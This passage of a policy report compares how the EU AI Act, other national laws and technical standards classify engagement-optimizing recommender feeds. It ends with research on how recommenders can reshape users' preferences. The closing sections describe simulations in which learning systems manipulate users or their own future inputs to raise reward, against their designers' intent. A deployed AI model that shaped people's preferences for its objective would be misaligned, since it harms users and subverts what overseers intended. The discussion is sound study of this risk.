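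An ordinary feed would most likely be lawful under Article 5, while one designed for compulsive use by children could plausibly be illegal. A banned feed exposes its provider to a possible fine of 7% of turnover, but the Act places no specific duties on the provider of a feed that falls just short of the ban. Hiring software that falls just short of a ban is still classed as high-risk, so its provider does have specific duties.

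### Behavior, preferences and incentives

Both bans apply only when behavior is distorted. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argue that this leaves preferences unprotected. They analyzed the version Parliament adopted in June 2023, but the final wording also focuses on behavior.

Their argument starts from the claim that preferences and behavior influence each other. A recommender infers what a user likes and adjusts what it shows. Those changes affect what the user does, and the new habits form new preferences, which the system then learns. The recommender could therefore alter a preference long before that preference leads to harmful behavior.

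In a hypothetical case, a 16-year-old's feed gradually gives him a taste for gambling videos. He watches no more than before and spends nothing, so an authority has no harmful behavior to point to. At 19 he opens a betting account and loses his savings. By then the influence is three years old, he has used a dozen other apps, and the feed has changed. Franklin and colleagues propose closing this gap by banning AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate people's preferences.

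The criticism of the Act's wording is correct, but a ban on changing preferences might be difficult to apply. Novels, teachers and friends also change people's preferences, usually without wronging anyone, so the law would need a way to separate manipulation from ordinary influence. Recital 29's reference to accumulated harm already covers some delayed losses, provided an authority can trace them.

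Franklin and colleagues suggest looking at incentives, intent and covertness. They cite an account of intent in which an AI system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there, and benefits when it does. By this test, a model that only predicts the next click probably doesn't intend to change preferences. It has other clips to choose from, but it neither predicts nor detects a lasting change in taste. A model like Pinterest's, which the company rewards when users take up new interests, comes closer to meeting the test. The test would therefore cover systems that plan to change preferences but not those that change them as a side effect, as a system with a misspecified objective easily could.

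*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that the Act also recognize harm to people's time and autonomy. This would make a large difference for feeds. If each of the 200 million users loses ten minutes a day that they later regret, the total is about 33 million hours a day, yet no court would call any one user's loss significant. Regulators would need a way to measure regret before they could enforce such a rule.

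Hildebrandt is more hopeful about what EU law can do. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, she argues that markets depend on legal rules, so the law can change which designs are profitable. Just as a company arranges the options its app's users face, she sees legislation as arranging the company's options by making some designs costly or unlawful.

Much of Hildebrandt's argument relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company must state a specific purpose for processing personal data and process only the data that purpose requires. If a feed's real purpose is to increase revenue, the company should have to say so. Hildebrandt expects that people might freely consent to data processing that finds them relevant videos, but would mostly refuse if they knew that the recommendations primarily served the platform or its advertisers. Those refusals would give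 companies a reason to change what the feed optimizes for, which the AI Act's risk tiers do not.

Her argument about the AI Act has held up less well. Writing about the 2021 proposal, she expected its duties on testing, performance metrics and documentation to improve recommenders that qualified as high-risk, but social feeds never qualified. She also thought some recommenders might eventually be illegal under the manipulation ban, though she warned that harm could be hard to prove and that much would depend on who bore the burden of proof and whether people could sue collectively. The restraint she hoped for on ordinary feeds now has to come mainly from the GDPR and the DSA.

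### AI inside platforms covered by the DSA

If the Commission has designated the video app as a very large online platform, both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act apply to its feed. Recital 118 of the 2024 AI Act dealt with this overlap. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, adds rules on who enforces the AI Act against such a platform.

That job now belongs to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the AI Act. Under the amended Article 75, it has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or are integrated into, a very large platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the platforms' reach and their "potential to cause complex and large societal harms". This differs sharply from "minimal or no risk",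 although it describes platforms as a whole, not recommenders specifically.

The AI Office can demand documents, order a company to explain its AI system and give access to it, and inspect the company's offices, copy records and question employees there. It can make a company's promises legally binding. If it finds a breach, it can order changes and impose fines. A company that doesn't comply can also face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

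The AI Office has few rules to enforce against the video feed, however. It can investigate whether the feed breaks an Article 5 ban, but it can't demand the risk assessment required for high-risk systems, because the provider doesn't have to produce one for the feed. Its powers will matter more for other AI on the same platform, such as a chatbot or a tool that targets job advertisements.

Recital 32 of the Omnibus also makes the platform's DSA risk assessment, its measures to reduce those risks and its independent audit the "first point of entry" for assessing its AI. DSA investigators may ask the AI Office whether a ban applies, and the AI Office can still open its own case. But under the recital, officials need the company's consent to use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other. If DSA investigators obtained messages about compulsive use, the AI Office would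 have to request them again under its own powers or get the company's permission. That will probably slow any manipulation case built on DSA evidence.

National authorities have a smaller role than the European Parliament wanted. Parliament's negotiating position, summarized in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, would have let the authority in a platform's home country act when the Commission had not opened a case. Under the final text, a national authority with well-founded suspicions can ask the AI Office to look into them, and the AI Office must reply within four months. Smaller video apps generally remain under national supervision.

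### The 2026 review

The Commission's first yearly report on the lists of banned and high-risk AI, dated 20 May 2026, doesn't mention recommender systems by name. The closest passage is a paragraph on AI that enables addictive design and dark patterns (interfaces that steer people into choices they didn't mean to make).

Several respondents to a public consultation raised the issue. The European Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and exploitation already cover the most harmful cases, and that consumer law and the DSA may cover such practices whether or not they involve AI. It still called them "an important area of concern" and said it would monitor them. This position is more cautious than "minimal or no risk", since it accepts that some AI-driven design could be harmful enough to ban. But the Commission did not explain how an authority would identify feeds that are harmful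 enough.

The Commission also considered a proposal about one kind of recommender, AI that ensures online services give suitable visibility to public-interest broadcasting. It found that this software's risk did not match that of the uses already on the high-risk list. The decision is little guide to the risk of engagement-optimizing feeds, because the software exists to correct for what those feeds leave out.

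The consultation ran in June and July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% proposed new bans, and around 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the relevant question as satisfied with the existing list, so the apparent support for leaving the lists alone includes respondents who gave no opinion. Member states mostly thought it was too early for changes, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and they had little experience with the bans.

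The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, covering January 2024 to May 2025. It set aside hypothetical risks and incidents that fell outside the Act or that other rules covered, and looked more closely at about 30%. The database collects incidents mostly from media reports, and the Commission acknowledged that it was incomplete. It is particularly unsuited to feeds, because 20,000 extra cases of a common sleep disorder would not make the news on a particular day, as a deepfake of a politician does, and so would not appear as an incident.

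The legal test for adding a feed to Annex III is also demanding. The Commission can add a use on its own authority only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. Parliament had put recommenders in the area covering democratic processes, which might fit a case based on harm to elections, but a case based on lost sleep or compulsive use doesn't clearly fit any area. The Commission doesn't have to review the list of areas until August 2028, and adding one would require new legislation.

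In 2026, legislators used the Omnibus to ban AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December. A provider can break these bans unintentionally if the system's design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it. A similar rule for compulsive use would have spared authorities from having to prove purposeful manipulation, but legislators would first have had to agree on how much use is too much. The Omnibus left the high-risk list unchanged, and the Commission's next review is due before the end of 2026.

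## How other AI laws and standards classified recommenders

The EU's decision to leave social media feeds off its high-risk list is typical of AI laws outside China. South Korea and the US state of Colorado passed laws that impose heavier duties on sensitive uses of AI, and neither lists feeds among those uses. But Canada's government and the senator in charge of Brazil's AI bill, like the European Parliament, proposed putting content ranking in the class of permitted systems with the heaviest duties. Canada's bill lapsed, and a committee of Brazil's Senate removed content ranking from that class five days before the full Senate passed the bill.

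Most of these laws, and the main technical standards, define AI partly by its outputs, and usually list "recommendations" as one of them. This brings feeds within their scope but does little to show how they classify feeds, because the word covers advice to a loan officer as well as the choice of the next video. It matters more whether a text names recommenders, which kind it means, and whether it considers what the system optimizes for. None of the texts compared here assesses a social feed and concludes that it is low risk. A government did assess one recommender in detail and rate it low in severity, but that system was used to sell food.

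### Canada's class for content prioritization

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The Act would have placed its main duties on "high-impact" systems, which the government was to define later by regulation. In March 2023, the government published a companion document with examples of the systems it was interested in. One was online content recommendation, because it could influence behavior, expression and emotion on a large scale.

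Members of Parliament wanted a definition in the bill itself. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent amendments with seven classes of high-impact use to the committee studying the bill. Class 4 covered AI that moderates content on "an online communications platform, including a search engine or social media service", or prioritizes the display of such content. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), explained the reasons for each class in an annex.

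Class 4 was much broader than the European Parliament's amendment because it had no threshold for the number of users and included search engines. A hobby forum with 2,000 members that sorted its posts with a small machine-learning model would have been running a high-impact system. The department responded that duties would grow with the risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need little mitigation. Under the EU's law, by contrast, a listed system generally takes on the whole set of duties.

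Most of the department's reasons for Class 4 concern bias and expression. For example, language models can misjudge the speech of minority groups and can treat people who describe violence they have suffered as if they were promoting it. In one sentence, the department also wrote that the algorithms behind social media tend to develop feedback loops "through reinforcement learning" (training by reward), which can harm users psychologically, especially children.

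This is closer to the problem of a misspecified objective than anything in the European Parliament's recital, because it attributes the risk to how the system learns. It is also brief and somewhat imprecise, since a platform that regularly retrains a click-prediction model can create a feedback loop without reinforcement learning. The department cited no study for it and did not mention engagement as the target. The department promised rules on testing, mitigation and monitoring, which might have led an inspector to examine the ranking weights, but it did not specifically propose examining those weights.

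The amendments would also have required the government, when changing the list later, to consider how severe and widespread the harm was, who suffered it, and whether existing law dealt with it adequately. On the last criterion, the case for listing feeds was stronger in Canada than in the EU, because Canada had no equivalent of the DSA.

Class 4 met some resistance. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told IT World Canada that the inclusion of moderation and prioritization "comes as a surprise", although the companion document had pointed toward it. At a committee hearing transcribed by openparliament.ca, one member singled out the word "moderation" and asked whether Class 4 went too far, since it could let the department monitor what happened on social media. By putting ranking and moderation in the same class, the government exposed its case for supervising feeds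 to objections against officials supervising speech.

Parliament never decided the question, because Bill C-27 lapsed when prorogation ended the session on 6 January 2025. The bill's hiring, biometrics and policing classes lapsed too.

### Brazil's entry on maximizing engagement

Brazil's Bill 2338, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023, resembles the EU's AI Act in that it bans some uses, lists others as high-risk and sets lighter duties for the rest. In June 2024, Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur (the member responsible for the text), presented a version that put recommenders on the high-risk list. The entry covered the large-scale and significantly automated production, curation, recommendation and distribution of content by internet applications, "with the objective of maximizing time of use and engagement" of the people affected.

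Among the laws and bills compared here, only Gomes's wording would have made a recommender high-risk because of its objective. The European Parliament had used the size of the platform, and Canada the type of service. Under Gomes's wording, a feed that ranked by predicted watch time would have been high-risk, but an equally large feed that ranked by date would not. A shop that recommended products to sell them would probably not have been high-risk either, but a film or music service that tried to keep subscribers watching or listening might have been.

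The weakness of a test based on the objective is that companies describe their own objectives. A platform could say that it maximizes satisfaction and uses watch time only to estimate it. X could point to the negative weights it puts on predicted blocks and reports. A regulator would then have to examine the code, experiments and internal targets to determine what the system maximized. Determining this is difficult, but it is the right question if the concern is a misspecified objective.

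A high-risk classification would have given users rights as well as imposing duties on companies. Under the June text, a person affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation that included the criteria for a decision and, where appropriate, their weighting, subject to trade secret protection. An X user might have learned how heavily the feed weighted a predicted reply. Users could also have contested a recommendation and asked for human review, which is better suited to loan refusals than to feeds because feeds make so many selections. A platform that shows 100 million people 300 posts a day makes 30 billion selections daily, and complaints about one in a million would require 30,000 reviews a day. The text allowed companies to use alternatives where human review was impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Still, these rights give some support to the view that the high-risk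 rules were designed for other systems.

The opponents who prevailed made different arguments. On 2 December 2024, Senator Marcos Rogério (2024) proposed an article under which only specific legislation could regulate the circulation of online content where freedom of expression might be affected, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. The next day, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), a statement by a research and advocacy group, warned that powerful industries, including the large platforms, wanted the recommender entry removed.

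Gomes removed it on 5 December. The committee's transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), records a reason, which the EU's negotiating papers do not. Gomes said that the entry was "excessively generic" and that its technical imprecision could have undesirable effects on important sectors, including ones linked to freedom of expression. He did not argue that feeds were safe or that the evidence of harm was weak.

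The charge of vagueness is partly fair, because "large scale" had no number attached and the entry covered producing content as well as ranking it. But Gomes also rejected amendments that would have kept or reworded the entry. He rejected another, Amendment 189, which would have classified the large-scale prioritization or amplification of content by applications open to minors as high-risk. He replied that the bill already protected minors by banning AI for producing child sexual abuse material. That reason is harder to defend, because such a ban does nothing about a feed that keeps a 12-year-old awake with legal videos.

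Gomes also removed criteria that regulators could have used to return feeds to the high-risk list. The June text let them add high-risk uses based on several criteria, including the number of people affected and the duration and frequency of use. According to the Senado Federal transcript, on 28 November Gomes accepted an amendment that deleted the criterion of large scale, explaining that most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data. But the criterion concerned how many people a system reached, which has little to do with how much data it was trained on. A week later he deleted the criterion on risks to information integrity, democracy and pluralism. The European Parliament had cited reach and public debate in defending its own high-risk entry for recommenders.

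Rogério's proposal became Article 77. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, translate it and list the twelve high-risk uses that remained, from student selection to border control. Article 77 may still let regulators make some rules, because it covers only aspects of online circulation "that may affect freedom of expression". A regulator could argue that a rule on autoplay or late-night notifications doesn't affect expression, but this would be harder to argue for a rule on ranking weights.

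A smaller change affected the ban on manipulation. Gomes's June version banned subliminal techniques whose "objective or effect" was to influence behavior harmfully. The Senate's version dropped the reference to subliminal techniques but applied only to systems built "with the purpose of" inducing harmful behavior. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing by a coalition of more than 50 civil-society groups, objected that such a purpose is subjective and hard to prove. A feed that encourages compulsive use as a side effect of maximizing watch time would probably fall outside the ban, as it might in the EU.

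How much the platforms influenced the deletion is uncertain. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024) quotes Senate sources who considered it "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. The reporters could not trace particular amendments to particular companies, and the Senate refused to give them the visitor lists for the committee's last meetings. They also found that Gomes had turned down other requests from industry.

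The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, as Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* records. In August 2025 the coalition asked deputies to restore the entry and add a condition that the system pose relevant risks to freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. That condition answers the complaint about vagueness reasonably well. The coalition's supporting argument is less tidy, since it begins with the faults of automated moderation and only later covers how feeds influence behavior.

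The deputies had not voted by June 2026. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses could agree. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) adds that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Meanwhile, Brazilian legislators had turned to child-safety law. CGI.br (2025), the country's internet steering committee, praised one bill for its controls on personalized recommendation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2026) notes a later proposal on persuasive design.

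### Laws built around decisions about individuals

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that operate in a listed area and could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The listed areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, student assessment, and judgments such as hiring and loan screening. Recommender feeds are not listed, though the government can add areas by presidential decree.

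Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, defined high-risk systems by a single concept, the "consequential decision," rather than by a list of sectors. A system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a consumer could get education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

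A feed doesn't fit Colorado's definition because none of the hundreds of selections it makes for each user every day grants or denies anything important. When a bank refuses someone a mortgage, a court can examine one decision, one applicant and one outcome. But if a teenager loses an hour of sleep each night for a year, no single selection caused it. The definition would exclude that feed however strong the evidence of harm became, so we can't infer from the exclusion how strong the evidence is.

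The definition would, however, cover some recommenders. A system that decides which tenants see an apartment, or which workers see a vacancy, could well be a substantial factor in a consequential decision. As in the EU, a jobs tab could be high-risk when a video tab was not. Even for the jobs tab, the harm at issue in Colorado was algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment, so wasting all users' time equally would not have counted.

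Colorado's legislators also listed technologies that were not high-risk unless they contributed to a consequential decision. The list includes AI-enabled video games and spam filters, the two examples of minimal risk that the European Commission used in 2021, as well as calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers. It also includes chatbots that answer questions and make "recommendations" under an acceptable-use policy, but not recommender systems. Legislators may have left recommender systems out because the main definition of high-risk already excluded them.

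### China's rules for the technique itself

When Gomes presented his text to the committee in November 2024, he said its principle was to regulate the use of AI and not the technology itself. Chinese regulators had started from the technology. The Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued at the end of 2021, have applied since 1 March 2022. They cover personalized feeds, ranking, search filtering, content generation, and the software that assigns orders to delivery drivers. They apply to any company that uses one of these techniques to provide an online service in mainland China, even if nobody has shown that the use is dangerous.

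Under these rules, a short-video company must tell users that it recommends content by algorithm and publish the system's basic principles, purpose and main workings. It must offer either recommendations that don't rely on personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns recommendation off. Users must be able to select or delete the tags the system uses to represent their interests. The man in the example whose woodworking feed fills up with street arguments could delete the "street arguments" tag without having to train the system by scrolling past them.

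The rules on addiction come closest to regulating what recommenders optimize for. Companies must regularly review their models, data and results, and may not set up models that induce addiction or excessive spending in users. A separate article forbids using recommenders to draw minors into internet addiction. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, the general rule doesn't require the regulator to show that the technique impaired an informed decision.

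But the regulators did not define addiction or say how much use is too much, and the rules do not forbid optimizing for watch time. A company that ranks by watch time can argue, as it would in Europe, that it offers entertaining videos. The usual fine for breaking the rules is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which by itself is negligible for a large platform. Officials can also take stronger measures, including ordering a company to suspend updates to a service.

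Regulators here also sort services into tiers, but by different criteria: their capacity to influence public opinion or mobilize people, the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how much the service intervenes in user behavior. A popular video feed would score high on nearly all of these. Services that can sway opinion must file details of their algorithms, including a self-assessment, with the government.

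Political control explains much of China's approach to recommenders. Companies must promote "mainstream values" and display approved kinds of information prominently on home pages and trending lists. The rules therefore push feeds away from compulsive use and toward what the state wants people to see, which need not be closer to what users want. They are good evidence that a government can write duties for recommenders as a technique, but weaker evidence about how a government that protects free expression should do so.

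They are also uncertain evidence that such duties work. In November 2024 the same four agencies opened a campaign against algorithmic problems on platforms, including addictive recommendation and "information cocoons", feeds that show people ever more of the same material. The agencies evidently thought the rules had not solved either problem after nearly three years.

### National guidance, from groceries to gatekeepers

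Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance whose second edition appeared in January 2020, advises companies to decide how closely people should supervise an AI system by estimating the probability and severity of harm. In one example, an online shop wants to automate its recommendations of food products using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The framework defines the harm as recommending products that don't meet customers' perceived needs. It rates the severity as low because the customer still decides whether to buy, and concludes that the shop can run the system without human involvement in each recommendation.

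This seems right for groceries. If the shop suggests oat milk to someone who wanted rice, the customer ignores it. The reasoning assumes that the customer makes a separate decision before anything happens, and that each bad recommendation is a self-contained mistake. A social feed may not fit these assumptions, because a video app can play the next clip automatically and the harm may come from the combined effect of many recommendations. If harm were defined differently, for example as regular loss of sleep, the same method could give a different answer.

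The example also shows how an assessment can overlook a system's objective. The regulators state that automation will meet the shop's commercial objective, then look for harm in the recommendations that fail. They don't consider that a system could meet its objective and still harm the customer, for instance by learning to offer sweets to people who are trying to eat less sugar. Elsewhere in the framework, they tell companies to weigh commercial objectives against risks, so a careful company might notice this problem itself.

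Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, had taken a much more worried view of large platforms in October 2019. It proposed a five-level pyramid of "criticality", from systems that need no special rules to those that governments should ban. The third level introduced approval before use. The commission discussed media intermediaries, such as social networks and search engines, separately because a few gatekeepers could endanger democracy. It recommended that lawmakers consider the full range of remedies for them, up to a licensing procedure. It also wanted these companies to offer users, at least as an option, a balanced selection of posts with a range of opinions.

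Licensing would correspond to at least the third level of the pyramid, though this is an inference from the remedy. The commission also listed addictive designs, dark patterns and the targeted exploitation of vulnerabilities as ethically indefensible uses of data. It did not propose a test for whether a feed's objective is good, but it clearly did not regard all recommenders as harmless.

The European Commission mentioned the five-level pyramid in its White Paper on AI four months later, as an example of what member states were considering. It adopted the general idea of matching rules to risk, but its proposal for high-risk applications left out the special treatment of media gatekeepers.

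### International and technical standards

Standards bodies mostly avoided sorting AI systems into risk tiers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its Framework for the Classification of AI Systems in 2022. The framework describes a system by the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model and its task. Recommenders come under personalization, one of seven tasks. A policymaker who used the framework to describe a social feed would record its scale and business model, whether users can opt out, and how it might affect their well-being. The framework does not convert this information into a level of risk or test whether the feed optimizes for what users want.

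Some of the entries would also be hard to fill in. A separate OECD report, *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* (2025), finds "very little public information" about how recommenders affect platform users. It concludes that the best methods for studying those effects are ones that companies use themselves and that only they have access to. An outside official could therefore easily classify a recommender's task and still know little about its effects.

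The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, in January 2023. The framework lists recommenders, classifiers and generative models as examples of the methods a company should identify when it describes a system. It assigns none of them a level of risk, and companies decide how much risk to accept. Its examples of possible harm, which include harm to psychological safety and democratic participation, are broad enough to cover social feeds.

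NIST also comes closer than the other standards bodies to addressing the problem of misspecified objectives. One of its technical recommendations is "construct validation", which means checking that a measurement captures what it is supposed to represent. A company that uses watch time to represent how worthwhile its videos are could ask a random sample of viewers how worthwhile they found them and see whether longer viewing went with higher ratings. This check would be especially relevant to feeds, but NIST doesn't apply it to them, and a company that openly uses watch time to represent advertising revenue could pass.

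The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published two AI standards in 2023. Neither sorts applications into risk tiers or treats recommenders as a separate category. ISO/IEC 42001, under which companies can be certified, sets requirements for managing AI within an organization, including assessing how a system might affect individuals and society. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk, adapted from ISO's general risk management standard.

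The general standard behind ISO/IEC 23894 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which suits feeds poorly because the objectives are the organization's. If a company wants people to watch more and its feed reliably makes them do so, there is little uncertainty and, in that narrow sense, little risk. The AI guidance tells companies to consider effects on individuals and society, so a conscientious assessment should cover lost sleep. But the company chooses the criteria and decides which risks to accept. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would show that the company had a process for making that choice, and two certified companies could reach opposite decisions about the same feed.

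The table compares the texts. "Not named" means only that recommenders have no entry of their own.

| Text | Are recommenders named? | Main example or scope | Is the objective assessed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2023 amendments (lapsed) | Yes, as high-impact | Search and social media | No, though the department cited feedback loops |
| Brazil, June 2024 draft | Yes, as high-risk | Feeds that maximize time and engagement | Yes, it determines the tier |
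| Brazil, Senate text of December 2024 | Only in Article 77, which defers to other legislation | Online content | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Not named | Essential services, hiring, loans | No |
| Colorado, 2024 Act as signed | Not named | Decisions on jobs, loans, housing | No, the concern is discrimination |
| China, 2022 rules | Yes, as a regulated technique | Feeds, search, shopping, delivery work | Partly, through disclosure of purpose and limits on addiction |
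| Germany, Data Ethics Commission | Yes, on gatekeeper platforms | Social networks and search | Partly, through its rejection of addictive design |
| Singapore, Model Framework | Yes, with low severity of harm | Online food shop | No, the example takes the shop's goal as given |
| OECD, classification framework | Yes, under personalization | Any sector | No |
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, as a type of method | Any sector | Indirectly, through construct validation |
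| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Not named as a category | Any organization | Left to the company |

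## What theory and simulation say about preference shaping

Computer scientists had been modeling harmful feedback loops for at least four years when Canada's industry department warned of them in 2023. Their models describe how a recommender could change what its users want and which software features make that more likely. All of the models use simulated or hypothetical users, so their results depend on untested assumptions about real people.

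### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a recommender system can get more clicks by changing what users like than by supplying what they already like. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, he said that the way to maximize clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more likely to click on whatever comes next. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he suggested that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so a system could get more clicks by pushing users toward extremes.

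Russell said recommendation algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". He called the available data suggestive but not conclusive, because platforms keep most of their data private. He doesn't think the companies intended the manipulation. As he describes it, the software has no concept of a person, only a history of clicks and a rule for choosing the next item.

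The argument needs several assumptions:

- What people see changes what they will click on later, and the change lasts long enough to matter.
- Some kinds of users produce more clicks than others, perhaps because they are more predictable or more enthusiastic.
- The system, or the process that trains it, gets credit for clicks that come later.
- The system has enough data to connect a post today with clicks in the future.
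- Changing the user pays better than the alternatives, such as matching the user's existing tastes more closely.

Suppose a system chooses two posts for a user, one after the other. Broad content has a click rate of 0.5 both times, for a total of 1.0 expected clicks. Provocative content has a click rate of 0.4 at first, but it changes the user so that the next rate is 0.9, for a total of 1.3. A system that plans one step ahead picks the broad content because 0.5 is higher than 0.4, while a system that plans two steps ahead picks the provocative content because 1.3 is higher than 1.0.

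The result depends on the numbers. If provocative content changes only some users, and the system gives the others broad content at the second step, opening with provocative content increases total clicks only when it changes more than 25% of users. If it changes everyone who stays but drives some users off the app, the gain disappears once a third of users leave. But even a small change in users can be enough if the system plans far enough ahead. If the change raises later click rates only from 0.50 to 0.51, the system recovers the 0.1 clicks it gave up at the start after ten more posts, and gains from then on.

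The noise of ordinary clicking would hide such a small effect in one user, but a company could detect it by comparing large groups. With two groups of about 39,000 users each, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.50 and 0.51 at the usual 5% significance level, and large platforms have many millions of users. Learning which sequence of posts changes which kind of person is much harder. With only three kinds of posts and 30 steps, there are about 206 trillion possible sequences. Learning algorithms don't need to try them all, but the assumption about data is hard to meet for anything subtler than an average effect.

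### Changing people without planning to

A system can also change people by accident. Suppose provocative content in the example starts with a click rate of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The short-sighted system now picks it only because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the user changes anyway. Franklin (2022) similarly argues in a set of lecture slides that showing people a narrow selection makes them more predictable, which benefits the system's owner even when nobody intended it.

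Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when this kind of drift can grow without limit. In their model, a user has an interest score for each item or category of items, and a higher score makes a click more likely. When interest is self-reinforcing, the score rises each time the user clicks on the item and falls each time the user ignores it. Jiang and colleagues call an interest "degenerate" if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

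The simplest version of the model has one equation:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

The number k sets how strongly current interest affects its next change, and b is a constant amount added each time. If b is 0 and interest starts at 1, a k of 0.1 makes interest grow to about 2.6 after the system has shown the item 10 times, and to about 117 after 50 times. With a k of −0.1, interest shrinks to 0.35 and then to almost nothing, as it would for someone who gets bored. Jiang and colleagues also proved that in a version with random ups and downs, interest only needs some chance of rising whenever it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling whenever it is below that level, to degenerate.

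They then simulated five recommenders, each of which showed a user five items out of 100 at every step for 5,000 steps. The user's interests drifted under all five, even one that picked items at random, though random selection produced the slowest drift. Interests drifted fastest under a system that always picked the items whose scores changed fastest, and second fastest under one that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five items. The second system did no planning. It was very good at giving the user what the user currently liked, which is roughly what engineers at most platforms try to build.

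The remedies that worked best were continual random exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time. An "item" in this model can be a whole category, and categories don't multiply the way individual videos do, so constant uploads to social platforms may not provide the second remedy. For example, a user may see different street arguments every day while the platform recommends more and more videos of that kind.

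The model treats users and items as independent of each other, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this is inconsistent with collaborative filtering, which draws on what other users have done. The more important uncertainty is psychological, because the recommender in the model only speeds up or slows down a process that depends on the user. If most people's interests behave as if k were negative, feeds will bore them before they radicalize them, but the equation doesn't determine the sign of k.

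### Incentives hidden by the training method

One response to Russell's argument is to design recommenders to optimize only immediate results, so that changing users earns them no reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this is harder than it sounds. They note that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by modeling its users better or by making them easier to predict. A company normally wants only the better model, but it measures accuracy, which rises either way.

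They distinguish between incentives that exist and incentives that a learning algorithm responds to. In the two-step example, both systems have an incentive to change the user, because both would get more clicks by doing so. The incentive is hidden from the short-sighted system, which never connects the first post with the second click, but changing the training method can reveal it.

The researchers tested whether a learner would invest in its own future circumstances, using a small game in which it repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that optimizes only for the current round should always defect, which is the desired behavior in this test. Ordinary short-sighted algorithms almost always passed.

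The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, and randomly adjusts their settings. With large populations, the learners often failed the test. Each learner was still maximizing its immediate reward, but selection favored those that happened to cooperate, because they had better circumstances later. Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs without this selection, even though the researchers had set the weight on future rewards to zero. It did not separate the effect of its current action from that of its previous one, because the two actions were usually the same.

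They also simulated a news recommender in which users became more interested in any topic the system put at the top, and used the service more or less depending on whether they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The audience usually ended up as a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which fits Russell's worry that better AI could make the outcome worse. Because the researchers built the changes in users into the simulation, it shows only that the training method can increase them.

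Interpreting real data requires distinguishing changes in people's preferences from changes in who uses the platform. Suppose a platform has 50 users who like arguments and 50 who like gardening, and its feed fills up with arguments. If 40 of the gardeners leave, the share of users who like arguments rises from 50% to 83%, although nobody's preferences have changed. A researcher who looked only at totals could easily mistake this for preference shaping.

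Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had caused. This worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

### A recommender that polarizes its users first

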